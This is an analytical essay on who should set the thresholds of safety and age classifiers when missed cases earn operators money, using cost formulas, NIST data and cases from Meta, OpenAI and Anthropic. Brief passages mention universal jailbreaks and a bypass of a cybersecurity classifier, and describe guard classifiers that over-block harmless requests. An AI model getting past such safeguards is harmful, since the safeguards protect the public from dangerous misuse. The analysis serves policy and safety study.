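# Who should set the threshold of a safety or age classifier when missed cases earn its operator money

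## How a threshold is chosen and where revenue enters

Online services use programs called safety classifiers to find harmful posts, messages and adverts, and age classifiers to find users below a legal age. ChatGPT, for instance, uses an age classifier to predict which of its users are minors. A classifier gives each case a score for how likely the content is to be harmful or the user to be under age. Somebody has to choose the threshold, the score at which the service blocks the post, suspends the account or asks for proof of age.

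The threshold is usually set by the operator, the company that runs the classifier on its own service. Any threshold lets some harmful cases through and stops some harmless ones, and the operator often earns money from whatever it lets through. A fraudulent advertiser pays for adverts just as an honest one does, and a 12-year-old who passes for an adult sees adverts or pays a subscription like any other user. The operator therefore has a financial incentive to be lenient. Some people would still leave the choice to the operator because it knows its service best. Others would have a public authority set the threshold, have an independent body check it, or let the operator choose but make its misses more expensive. The case for each option depends on how strong the operator's incentive is, which can partly be calculated.

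### Scores and errors

Suppose a service has 1,000 accounts, minors hold 100 of them, and an age classifier gives each account one of five scores. The minors' share of accounts, 10%, is the base rate.

| Score | Accounts | Minors | Adults | Strict threshold (0.10) | Lenient threshold (0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 50 | 44 | 6 | act | act |
| 0.40 | 50 | 20 | 30 | act | let through |
| 0.20 | 100 | 20 | 80 | act | let through |
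| 0.05 | 200 | 10 | 190 | let through | let through |
| 0.01 | 600 | 6 | 594 | let through | let through |
| All accounts | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | | |
| Minors caught | | | | 84 | 44 |
| Missed cases | | | | 16 | 56 |
| False alarms | | | | 116 | 6 |

At the strict threshold the operator acts on 200 accounts. Of these, 84 belong to minors and 116 are false alarms, adults whom the service treats as minors. Another 16 accounts are missed cases, minors whom the service treats as adults. With the same classifier and the same scores, the lenient threshold reduces false alarms to 6 and raises missed cases to 56.

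Meta's moderation shows the same trade-off. In early 2025 the company raised the thresholds of its automated moderation systems and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. It had estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that mistakes in the US fell by half. Over the same months, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of what people viewed on Facebook to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise partly to more sharing of such content and partly to its own efforts to reduce mistakes. The share of views hardly changed for most other kinds of violation.

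The trade publication Social Media Today objected that a company which removes far less content will make fewer mistakes anyway. The table shows the same effect. At the strict threshold, only 42% of the accounts the operator acts on belong to minors, compared with 88% at the lenient one. This share, which statisticians call precision, rises here as the operator becomes more lenient, while missed cases more than triple. Later that year, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced a worldwide figure for enforcement precision. Better software would improve such a figure, but so would acting only on near-certain cases, so a reader also needs a figure for missed cases to tell which has happened.

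Age tests give clearer error rates because the testers know everyone's true age. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues tested six prototypes for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (2024). They used a challenge age, which the tester sets above the legal age to leave a margin for error. Anyone whose estimated age falls below it must give further proof. For a legal age of 18, raising the challenge age from 22 to 31 cut the share of minors who passed the British firm Yoti's prototype from 6.9% to 0.3%, but raised the share of adults who had to give further proof from 4.7% to 19.9%. The figures for minors are weighted averages in which 17-year-olds count the most. Raising a challenge age makes a test stricter, whereas raising the threshold on a score for being under age makes it more lenient.

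NIST uses "false positive" in the opposite sense from content moderation, where it normally means a harmless item that the system stops. In NIST's age tests, a false positive is a missed case: an under-age person whom the software judges to be at or above the challenge age. A "false negative" is an adult who has to give further proof. NIST (2026) still uses the terms this way in its current report cards. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* gave the lowest false positive rate at a challenge age of 25 as 0.017, for a new algorithm from the firm Dermalog. That rate refers to minors who got through, not to adults whom the software wrongly stopped.

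The scores in the table are calibrated, which means that each score matches the actual share of minors. For example, exactly 20% of the accounts with a score of 0.20 belong to minors. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that with a calibrated score, one knows how to move the threshold when the costs of the two errors or the base rate change. Many classifiers are not well calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine safety classifiers built on language models, on 12 benchmarks, and found enough miscalibration to recommend that developers report it with each release. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes an extreme case, a classifier that reasons in text before it answers and puts 99.8% of its scores at almost exactly zero or one. When false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless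 cases, it kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones. Such a model leaves the operator hardly any threshold to choose, so picking the model in effect also picks the operating point.

### The best threshold for everyone affected

Whether 16 misses and 116 false alarms are better than 56 and 6 depends on how bad each error is. Let B be the cost of one wrongful block and H the cost of one missed case, counting everybody whom the error affects. Take an account that belongs to a minor with probability p. Blocking it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p)B. Letting it through is a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of pH. Blocking is the cheaper course when (1 − p)B is less than pH, which rearranges to

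p > B / (B + H).

With B = 1 and H = 9, the threshold is 1/10, or 0.10. This agrees with the table, where the weighted errors total 116 × 1 + 16 × 9 = 260 at the strict threshold and 6 × 1 + 56 × 9 = 510 at the lenient one. Also acting on the accounts at 0.05 would catch 10 more minors but add 190 false alarms, raising the total from 260 to 360.

The formula is standard. Elkan (2001) pointed out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be right to treat a case as belonging to the less likely class, which many people find uncomfortable. Four in five of the accounts at 0.20 belong to adults, but the rule still favours acting on them because missing the one minor is worse than wrongly acting on the four adults. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives a threshold of 0.8 for the opposite situation, where a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss.

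The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer from a threshold how bad a miss is taken to be relative to a false alarm. In a medical example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man whose threshold for having a biopsy is a 20% risk of prostate cancer is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In general, a threshold t implies that H is (1 − t)/t times B. A service that acts at 0.50 therefore treats a missed minor and a wrongly stopped adult as equally bad. A threshold of 95% certainty, such as Meta's for banning advertisers it suspected of fraud, implies that a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as a miss.

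B and H are judgements, and people who disagree in good faith about a threshold often disagree about these values. Both also depend on what happens to people who are misclassified. In the NIST setting, an adult whose estimated age is below the challenge age has to show a document, which is a nuisance. An adult who loses an account with ten years of photographs in it is harmed much more, and the larger B calls for a higher threshold. The simple rule also assumes that every error of a given kind does equal damage and that the damage adds up.

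### The operator's own threshold

The operator faces a different calculation. Suppose that it earns r from every case it lets through, adult or minor, and that each missed case brings an expected penalty L. This L includes fines, damages, departing advertisers and bad publicity, each multiplied by the chance that it happens, so a fine of 200 that follows one missed case in a hundred contributes 2. Letting an account through brings the operator r − pL on average. Blocking it brings nothing. Blocking pays only when r − pL is negative, that is, when

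p > r / L.

With r = 1 and L = 2, the operator's threshold is 0.50. In the table, the operator earns 950 from the accounts it lets through at that threshold and pays 112 in penalties, leaving 838. With the classifier off, it would earn 1,000 and pay 200, leaving 800. At 0.10, the threshold that is best for everyone together, it would earn 800 and pay 32, leaving 768, which is less than it would keep with no classifier.

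When L is below r, the operator never blocks, because even an account that certainly belongs to a minor is worth r − L, which is positive. Elkan states the general condition that if missing a true case costs the decider no more than catching it, the best policy is to label everything harmless. Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, reach the same condition in an economic model of a platform that charges firms, some of them harmful, a price for each interaction with its users. Where a higher price would not drive the harmful firms away, the platform spends money on detecting them only if the price it collects from each one is less than the liability it expects from keeping it. If the platform bears no liability and the firms can pay little of the damage themselves, it does no screening. The comparison of r with L is the same in both cases, although their platform chooses how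 much to spend on detection and the operator here chooses a threshold for scores it already has.

Revenue accounts for little of the gap between the operator's threshold and the social threshold in the example. If the operator had to bear the whole harm of a missed case, so that L were 9, its threshold would be 1/9, or 0.11, almost the social one. Most of the difference between 0.11 and 0.50 arises because seven of the nine units of harm fall on somebody else. Banks also earn something on each payment they approve, but a bank that bears the loss from fraud has reason to be strict without being ordered to. In Elkan's illustration, the bank earns 2% of a legitimate card payment and loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. It gains $20 in goodwill and deterrence when it refuses a fraudulent payment and loses $20 when it refuses a legitimate one. On those figures, it should refuse a $1,000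 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4%.

The threshold r/L assumes that the score is calibrated, the operator cares only about profit, and every case brings in the same revenue. The last assumption is the least realistic. An advertiser who spends heavily has a larger r, and if r rises to 1.8 while L stays at 2, the operator's threshold for that advertiser rises to 0.90. In the model of *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021), a platform funded by advertising moderates differently from one funded by subscriptions. L can also rise for reasons other than the law. Hua and Spier show that buyers on a retail platform pay less when they can see the risk, which gives the platform a reason to screen. That pressure weakens when buyers cannot observe the screening or do not take the full harm into account, and Hua and Spier include children among those who give too little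 weight to risks.

The formula also assumes that a wrongful block costs the operator only the lost revenue. In practice, adults who are blocked complain, and some leave for good. If each wrongful block brings an extra cost k, the operator gains from blocking only when p exceeds (r + k)/(L + k). With k = 1, the operator's threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Hua and Spier find an effect in the same direction when they allow their platform to block safe firms by mistake. Part of k reflects the adult's annoyance, which is a real harm and belongs in B too.

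A cheap second check, by contrast, lowers the operator's best threshold. Suppose that 80% of wrongly stopped adults prove their age and stay, while minors cannot pass. If there are no extra complaint costs, the operator loses only a fifth of an adult's revenue on each false alarm, and its best threshold falls from 0.50 to about 0.17 with no change in the penalty. The check does not change the best threshold for an operator whose L is below r. For other operators, the design of the check can matter as much as the size of the fine.

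### How strictness changes while the number stays put

A published threshold is only one of the settings that determine how strict a service is. The effective threshold is how strict the service is once everything that happens after scoring is counted. For example, the strict operator in the table announces a threshold of 0.10 and sends all 200 accounts above it to human reviewers before acting. If the reviewers have time for only 50 and start with the highest scores, they find 44 minors and the service misses 56, the same ones the lenient threshold misses, even though its published threshold is still 0.10. If the reviewers took accounts in random order, they would find about 21 minors.

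Some limit on review is reasonable because review costs money. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) shows when review is worthwhile. The best policy passes low scores, blocks high ones and reviews a band in between. The band narrows and eventually disappears as review gets more expensive. Applying this reasoning to the two sets of costs above, an error-free review that costs 0.3 is worthwhile for everyone together at scores from about 0.03 to 0.70. For the operator with r = 1 and L = 2, the band starts only at 0.30. If review costs 0.6, that operator would review nothing, although reviewing scores from about 0.07 to 0.40 would still be worthwhile for everyone together.

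Defaults matter for the same reason. The two middle groups in the table, at 0.40 and 0.20, contain 40 minors and 110 adults. A service that calls these accounts "uncertain" has adopted the lenient threshold if it leaves them unrestricted until it knows more, and the strict one if it restricts them.

The number of strikes an operator allows before suspending an account is harder to see from outside. The Post Millennial quotes unsealed court testimony by Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety, that an account could incur 16 violations for prostitution and sexual solicitation and would face suspension at the 17th. If a classifier caught 84% of such posts, an account under that rule would make about 20 on average before suspension. Under a one-strike rule with the same classifier threshold, it would make one or two.

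Appeals and penalties apply to cases the classifier has already flagged. If blocked users can get back in by ticking a box that says "I am over 18", and half of the 84 blocked minors do so, missed cases rise from 16 to 58. A difficult appeal keeps out minors, but also wrongly blocked adults. Softening a penalty, for example by showing a harmful post to fewer people instead of deleting it, leaves some of the harm in place and usually some of the revenue. But it also makes each false alarm less serious, which justifies a lower threshold. An operator that softens the penalty follows the social rule if it lowers the threshold to match, and becomes more lenient if it leaves the threshold unchanged.

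A classifier's strictness can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied small safety classifiers that read the internal state of a language model. They set each threshold to stop 1% of harmless prompts, then kept it fixed while replacing the underlying model with an updated version. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts stopped rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. This false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one, so most of the large shifts made the classifier stricter. Drift is therefore poor evidence of a motive. Stronger evidence would be an operator quickly repairing the shifts that reduced its revenue and being slow to repair the others.

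A threshold's meaning can also change when an operator copies it from one service to another. Elkan shows how to adjust a probability that is correct at one base rate for use at another. On a service where minors hold 10% of accounts, an account with a score of 0.20 has a one in five chance of belonging to a minor. On a service where they hold 1%, and where minors and adults otherwise look the same to the classifier, the true chance is about 2%. An operator that acted on the uncorrected score would stop about 44 adults for every minor at that score, compared with four on the first service.

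### Directional bias

An operator shows directional bias when its errors favor its revenue by more than its stated reasons justify. This definition compares the threshold those reasons imply with the effective threshold. If a company tells parents that missing a minor is nine times as serious as wrongly stopping an adult, it has committed itself to a threshold near 0.10. If its service actually stops only accounts that score above 0.50, it is treating the two errors as equally serious. The 40 extra minors who get in as a result are the measure of the bias.

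An inaccurate classifier is a different problem from a badly chosen threshold. At a challenge age of 25, Hanaoka and colleagues found that 2.9% of minors passed Yoti's prototype, while 8.2% of adults had to give further proof. For a prototype from Neurotechnology, the figures were 22.0% and 10.7%. Neurotechnology's prototype is worse on both measures, and no threshold would make it perform like Yoti's. Such inaccuracy loses the operator adult customers as well as letting minors in, so it is not evidence of a motive, though an operator that profits from misses has less reason to pay for a better classifier.

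Sincere concern about false alarms is much harder to distinguish from bias, because concern and revenue both give an operator reason to block less. When Meta relaxed its automated enforcement in 2025, the free-speech group FIRE welcomed the change, arguing that automated flagging will always stop some legitimate posts. An operator can hold that view in good faith. If it weighed a wrongful block and a missed case equally and earned nothing from either, it would choose a threshold of 0.50. A purely profit-seeking operator with r = 1 and L = 2 would choose the same threshold and produce the same errors in the table. A recorded reason could distinguish the two if it were specific enough to imply a ratio of B to H, which an outsider could compare with the threshold. A statement that the operator takes safety seriously is too general for that comparison.

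## The case for letting the operator choose

People who would leave the choice to the operator argue first that it is well placed to know how the classifier is performing. The operator sees the scores, the appeals and many of the errors that come to light later. It can notice within days that a software update has shifted the scores, or that teenagers have found a way round the classifier, and adjust the threshold. A threshold fixed by an authority may stop being suitable when the software or the users' behaviour changes.

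The operator also decides what happens to a flagged account, and it can match that response to its confidence. In the example of the 1,000 accounts, a wrongful block counted as a loss of 1, a missed minor counted as a loss of 9, and the best threshold for everyone together was 0.10. Suppose the service stops blocking accounts and only hides some kinds of content until the user proves their age. If this protects minors just as well and wrongly restricting an adult counts as a loss of only 0.25, the best threshold drops to 0.25/9.25, or about 0.03. It is then worth acting on the 200 accounts that score 0.05, because protecting the 10 minors among them avoids a loss of 90, while restricting the 190 adults causes a loss of 47.5. An authority that set only the threshold would have to guess how the operator would treat flagged accounts.

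The other argument is that even a selfish operator may have reason to be strict. An operator that lets too much through risks being fined, losing users, upsetting employees, worrying investors who care about the company's name, and driving away advertisers who do not want to appear next to harmful posts. All of these harms are part of L, the expected penalty for a missed case. But the argument requires L to be well above r, the revenue from a case, and Meta's 95% threshold for banning advertisers it suspected of fraud suggests that L is not always that high.

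### How ChatGPT predicts age

OpenAI designed ChatGPT's age classifier and decides how to act on the result, which makes it a useful test of the view. *Building towards age prediction* (OpenAI, September 2025) announced a system to estimate whether a user is over or under 18. The company wrote that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflict. If it was not confident about someone's age or had incomplete information, it would default to the under-18 version and give adults a way to prove their age.

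The rollout began in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the classifier uses the account's age, the times of day the user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about. If the classifier predicts that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT reduces graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role play, and content that promotes extreme dieting. The account otherwise keeps working. An adult whom the classifier misjudges can verify their age through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops predicting that user's age.

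This design makes good use of what an operator knows. The prediction can change as evidence accumulates, so a minor who passes as an adult in the first week may lose the adult version in the tenth. A single check at sign-up would never correct the error. The restriction is also mild and reversible, which justifies a low threshold. But the promise to default to the safer version applies only to doubtful cases, and neither announcement gives a number for how much doubt is enough. One operator may consider an account with a 20% chance of belonging to a minor doubtful, while another may feel confident that it belongs to an adult.

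TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that more than a few adult subscribers had been put in the teen version. Many of them objected to being misread by a chatbot and to having to give more personal details to correct the mistake. One user threatened to cancel the subscription and delete the account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. Such refusals weaken the second check. The earlier calculation assumed that 80% of wrongly stopped adults would prove their age and stay, which put the operator's best threshold at about 0.17. If only 40% would, the best threshold rises to about 0.38.

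The complaints support the claim that an operator hears from the adults it wrongly restricts, and they show that OpenAI accepted some anger from paying customers. But a 15-year-old who gets the adult version has no reason to complain, and the parents may never find out. An operator that adjusts its system in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it more lenient over time, even if nobody there wants that.

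One version of this view gives parents part of the choice, since they know their child's age and have their own idea of how much a mistake would matter. In 2025 OpenAI called parental controls the most reliable tool for families until age prediction was ready. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the current settings, which let parents who link their account to their teenager's set quiet hours, schedule study hours and receive notifications in some high-risk situations. Teenagers whose parents have not linked an account get no benefit from these settings and depend most on the classifier. Correct classification does not guarantee protection either. The child-safety group Common Sense Media tested the teen version and judged it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

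### The adult mode

In October 2025, a month after OpenAI announced its plan for age prediction, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT would allow erotic content for verified adults. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes how he defended the decision against critics. One critic, a lawyer quoted in Fortune (2025), asked how the company would keep children out. OpenAI pointed to the coming age classifier and its cautious default.

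If the adult version of ChatGPT includes erotica, as planned, each minor the age classifier misses will come to more harm, so the threshold should fall. For example, if H, the harm from a missed case, rises from 9 to 24 while the harm from a wrongful restriction stays at 1, the best threshold for everyone together falls from 0.10 to 0.04. An operator that launches such a feature without lowering its threshold becomes too lenient.

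According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI briefed its advisory council on wellbeing and AI about its planned erotic mode in January 2026, and the members unanimously objected. They argued that AI erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to reach it. OpenAI had told them it meant to go ahead anyway. Altman had also suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

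At one stage, OpenAI's age classifier treated about 12% of minors as adults. Around 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so that rate would have put about 12 million of them in the adult version. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported OpenAI's reply that its classifier performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

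Industry standards vary widely. In the NIST tests, one firm's prototype let through more than seven times as many minors as another's at the same challenge age, although those prototypes estimate age from a photograph of a face and ChatGPT's classifier uses behaviour. Interpreting the 12% figure also requires knowing what share of adults OpenAI was restricting at the time, which the press reports don't give. A share of 2% would mean that the classifier was good and OpenAI could have set a stricter threshold without restricting too many adults, while 40% would mean that the classifier was weak and the threshold was already strict. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) put the error rate at about 10% and described it as one in ten users of any age, which is a different quantity.

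OpenAI first planned to launch the adult mode in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, saying other work had priority. Later that month it put the project on hold indefinitely. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reported that the company wanted long-term research into the effects of explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. By September the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

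Someone who trusts operators can read this as restraint without a regulator. None of the reports mentions an order to stop. The advisers objected in January, and OpenAI postponed the feature in early March, before the Journal's story made the 12% public. Employees asked whether the product fitted the company's mission. The Next Web reported that investors wondered why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". These pressures are supposed to keep an operator honest. OpenAI could also drop the feature that would have made missing a minor so harmful, instead of trying to catch more minors. A rule about thresholds would not have included that option.

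A sceptic can point out that OpenAI was ready to overrule unanimous advice and shelved the feature only after newspapers had reported the objections and the error rate. By then the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into chatbots and children. At least eight lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and OpenAI listed them among its top business risks that same week. OpenAI also had more ordinary reasons to shelve the feature. Models trained on sexual material produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out, and the company was cutting side projects, including its video app Sora. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* described a shift towards productivity tools.

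The sceptic's account fits the order of events somewhat better, but it does not refute the case for the operator, because outside pressure is part of what makes L large. The investors in effect compared r with L and found r too small. They might have accepted a more lucrative feature with the same risks. Part of L came from courts and a federal inquiry, so the episode cannot show how OpenAI would have behaved if its critics had had no legal backing. It is also weak evidence about thresholds, because OpenAI dropped a feature and the reports contain no mention of it making the age classifier stricter.

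### Adverts and the age line

Advertising, a more routine source of revenue, also depends on the classifier. Under OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, the company may show adverts to adults on the free and Go plans, but it currently shows none to teens on any plan. On those two plans, OpenAI can therefore earn money from missed cases, because a minor whom the classifier takes for an adult can see adverts. It loses money on false alarms, because an adult taken for a minor sees no adverts until the mistake is corrected.

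This incentive doesn't prove anyone's intent, and it may be small. Because a restricted account stays open, the operator loses only the advertising income and any customers who leave in annoyance. If adverts bring in 0.2 per account and L is 2, the operator's own threshold is 0.10, the same as the best threshold for everyone in the first example.

The incentive exists only because OpenAI protects teens from adverts. If it showed adverts to everyone, its advertising income would not depend on how it classified users by age, but teens would be worse off. Any operator that gives up income from minors to protect them creates the same incentive. Such an operator could avoid the problem by showing adverts only to adults who have proved their age, but it would lose the income from adults who have not.

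### How the revenue model changes moderation

In *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology*, the marketing scholars Liu, Yildirim and Zhang model a platform that cares only about revenue. Potential users are spread evenly along a scale of extremeness from 0 to 1. A user at point x gains αx from posting, so the most extreme users enjoy it most. Reading is worth v to each user, minus a loss for every post more extreme than the user's own. The platform removes every post above a cut-off y, and people who know that their posts will be removed do not join.

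A platform funded by advertising earns the same amount from each user, so it wants as many users as possible. It removes extreme posts only if doing so attracts more mild users than the number of extreme users it drives out, which happens when α is below √(2v). A subscription platform chooses a fee as well as a cut-off. A lower cut-off is stricter. The table compares both platforms with a social planner who adds up the benefits to all users, for α = 0.2 and v = 0.25.

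| Who chooses | Best cut-off | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising platform | √(2v) | 0.71 |
| Social planner | ½(α + √(α² + 4v)) | 0.61 |
| Subscription platform | √(2v/3) | 0.41 |

In this example, the advertising platform attracts 47% of potential users if it removes nothing and 71% if it uses its best cut-off. It therefore moderates a good deal without any threat of a fine, which supports the case for the operator. But it removes too few users, because it keeps some whose posts do more harm to others than good to themselves. The subscription platform removes some users whom the planner would keep, because those who remain will then pay more. It is also less likely than the advertising platform to moderate at all, since its fee already deters the mildest users, who would have gained most from moderation.

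The model then allows for imperfect software, which removes a post above the cut-off with probability ½ + k and a post below it with probability ½ − k. At k = 0 the software removes posts at random, and at k = ½ it makes no mistakes. The subscription platform always wants perfect software, as the planner does. The advertising platform may prefer imperfect software even when better software is free, if users do not mind removals much. Some extreme users stay because the software misses many of their posts, and advertisers pay to reach them as they do other users. If the software is too inaccurate, mild users leave, so advertising revenue is highest at an intermediate level of accuracy.

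This weakens the argument that operators should set the threshold because they know their classifiers best. An operator may know better than anyone how its classifier fails and still have no reason to fix it. When an executive blames the limits of the technology, the operator may have partly chosen those limits.

Liu, Yildirim and Zhang compared their results with the written policies of 103 social media platforms. Only two did not moderate content, and both got most of their revenue from subscriptions. Platforms funded by advertising tended to have less restrictive policies than those funded by subscriptions. The researchers do not consider this conclusive, and a written policy can differ greatly from the threshold a platform actually applies.

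The model fits ordinary offensive posts better than it fits age checks or dangerous requests. In the model, a missed post hurts other users, and the platform moderates because they might leave. But a minor who gets the adult version of a chatbot may be happy with it, and the victims of a weapon built with a chatbot's help may never have been customers. In those cases, the risk of losing users gives the operator much less reason to be strict.

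### Strict classifiers for dangerous requests

Even so, AI developers have been strict in an area where false alarms turn away paying customers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the risks and safeguards of a family of models, describes a system in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and cybersecurity, and a second model reads them and blocks dangerous answers. On a set of deliberately difficult test cases, the whole system caught 94.8% of the high-risk ones in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity.

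OpenAI justified its threshold without quantifying how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. It said the cybersecurity safeguards on Sol, the strongest model in the family, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. It acknowledged that this inconveniences harmless users, offered them an easy way to retry on a less capable model, and said it preferred to start conservatively and learn from real use.

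Its argument for tolerating the remaining misses was that severe harm takes many successful steps. If each step had an independent 19.4% chance of slipping through, an attacker would get three in a row past the system only 0.7% of the time. But the steps are not independent once an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets many different requests past the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found such jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it learned of, and the institute expected to find more.

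The system card gives no false alarm rate for this system. The 94.8% figure could come from an accurate classifier or from one that blocks nearly every question about biology, so readers cannot work out how many harmless requests OpenAI was willing to block for each dangerous one it stopped. The nearest figure covers only the model's own refusals, before the scanning system acts. Sol avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of harmless biology prompts, compared with 91.7% for its predecessor.

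Anthropic at first blocked nearly every question about biology. It sets its classifiers to stop some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through, and calls this a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users but thought misuse could be catastrophic. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.001, which many innocent questions about viruses would exceed. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reported a disease researcher's complaint that the classifier had reacted even to the word "Hello".

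These choices conflicted with Anthropic's revenue less than they seem to. When the classifier stops a request, Fable 5 passes it to a weaker model, so the customer still gets an answer and has some reason to keep paying. Anthropic also wrote that the alternative to a broad classifier was to hold the model back for weeks or months, so a strict threshold let the company start earning sooner from everybody who had no questions about biology. Outside pressure also played a part. Anthropic trained a stricter cybersecurity classifier in June 2026, after Amazon researchers had found a way around the old one and the US government had intervened. It admitted that the new classifier would flag more harmless coding requests.

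Still, Anthropic could have annoyed fewer customers by choosing a narrower margin, and it did not. Operators do seem willing to give up some revenue when one missed case could be a catastrophe blamed on them. Most operators have a much weaker motive when the harm from misses is spread over many users and hard to trace.

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, retrained it and reported that about 85% fewer biology requests were going to the weaker model. Fable 5 still did not answer requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design. The company said the new classifier was better at distinguishing harmless questions from dangerous ones and still generally caught the dangerous ones. To check whether the change had reduced safety, an outsider would need to know what share of dangerous requests each version missed, and the announcement does not include those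 figures.

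## The case for a public authority fixing the number

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves how many harmless questions about biology their classifiers would stop. Some people think no company should make such a choice for everyone else, however carefully. They argue that choosing a threshold means weighing harm to one group against harm to another, that this is a value judgement which knowledge of the software cannot settle, and that people who profit from one answer should not make the judgement for those who bear the harm. If they are right, somebody other than the operator should set the threshold, and the obvious candidate is a legislature or a regulator that answers to it.

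### How much evidence is enough

The first two premises come from the philosophy of science. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) argued that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. People want to be much surer about the drug, for ethical rather than statistical reasons.

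A threshold implies a numerical judgement of how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. An engineer can count the minors it catches and the adults it stops, but the engineer's opinion on whether that trade-off is acceptable counts for no more than that of a parent or of an adult who would rather not show a passport.

Richard Jeffrey objected in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Rudner had already replied that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey's division of labour is easier to apply to a classifier than to a laboratory, because a classifier produces a score before anyone applies a threshold. That helps the case for a public authority, which could set the threshold while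 the company supplies the scores.

Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) gives a reason to doubt that the two jobs separate so neatly. Douglas found the kind of judgement Rudner described at several stages of research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Researchers had to choose a significance level, decide which borderline patches in rat livers were tumours, and pick a model for estimating the risk at low doses. Three groups of pathologists examined the same slides and reported different numbers of tumours, and the group reviewing them for the paper industry reported the fewest.

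Operators make similar choices when they tell human raters how to label training examples. If an operator tells raters to label every doubtful post as harmless, the classifier learns to give such posts low scores, and a legal threshold of 0.10 will let most of them through. Age classifiers leave less room for this because a date of birth is a fact. Douglas's work strengthens the claim that thresholds involve values, but it also suggests that an authority can't settle those values by fixing one number, especially for harmful content.

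No age check stops every minor without also stopping a great many adults, and setting the legal age at 18 does not determine how many errors of each kind to accept. Choosing the threshold therefore still requires a value judgement, beyond technical compliance with the one the legislature made when it set the age.

### Whether profit disqualifies the operator

The third premise is too strong. Carmakers decide how much to spend on brakes, and dentists earn money from the fillings they recommend. Societies usually respond to such conflicts with minimum standards, inspections and damages, but leave the decision to the carmaker or dentist. The premise is more persuasive when the people at risk cannot judge the danger and outsiders rarely see the mistakes, as is the case for minors whom an age classifier misses.

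A regulator may set the threshold too strictly because it bears only part of the harm its errors cause, which is much the same reason that an operator is too lenient. Newspapers will blame the regulator if they find children on a pornography site, but few will notice if thousands of adults give up at an identity check. The danger is greater with speech, because a government that fixes the threshold for removing posts decides how much lawful speech the software will suppress, and a later government could make the threshold stricter for topics it dislikes. Setting a challenge age for pornography gives a government no comparable power, so the argument for a public number is better suited to age checks than to the moderation of opinions.

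The premises also don't establish that an authority should fix the number. Even if the operator should not make the final decision, an authority could inspect the operator's choice or make missed cases more expensive without setting the threshold itself.

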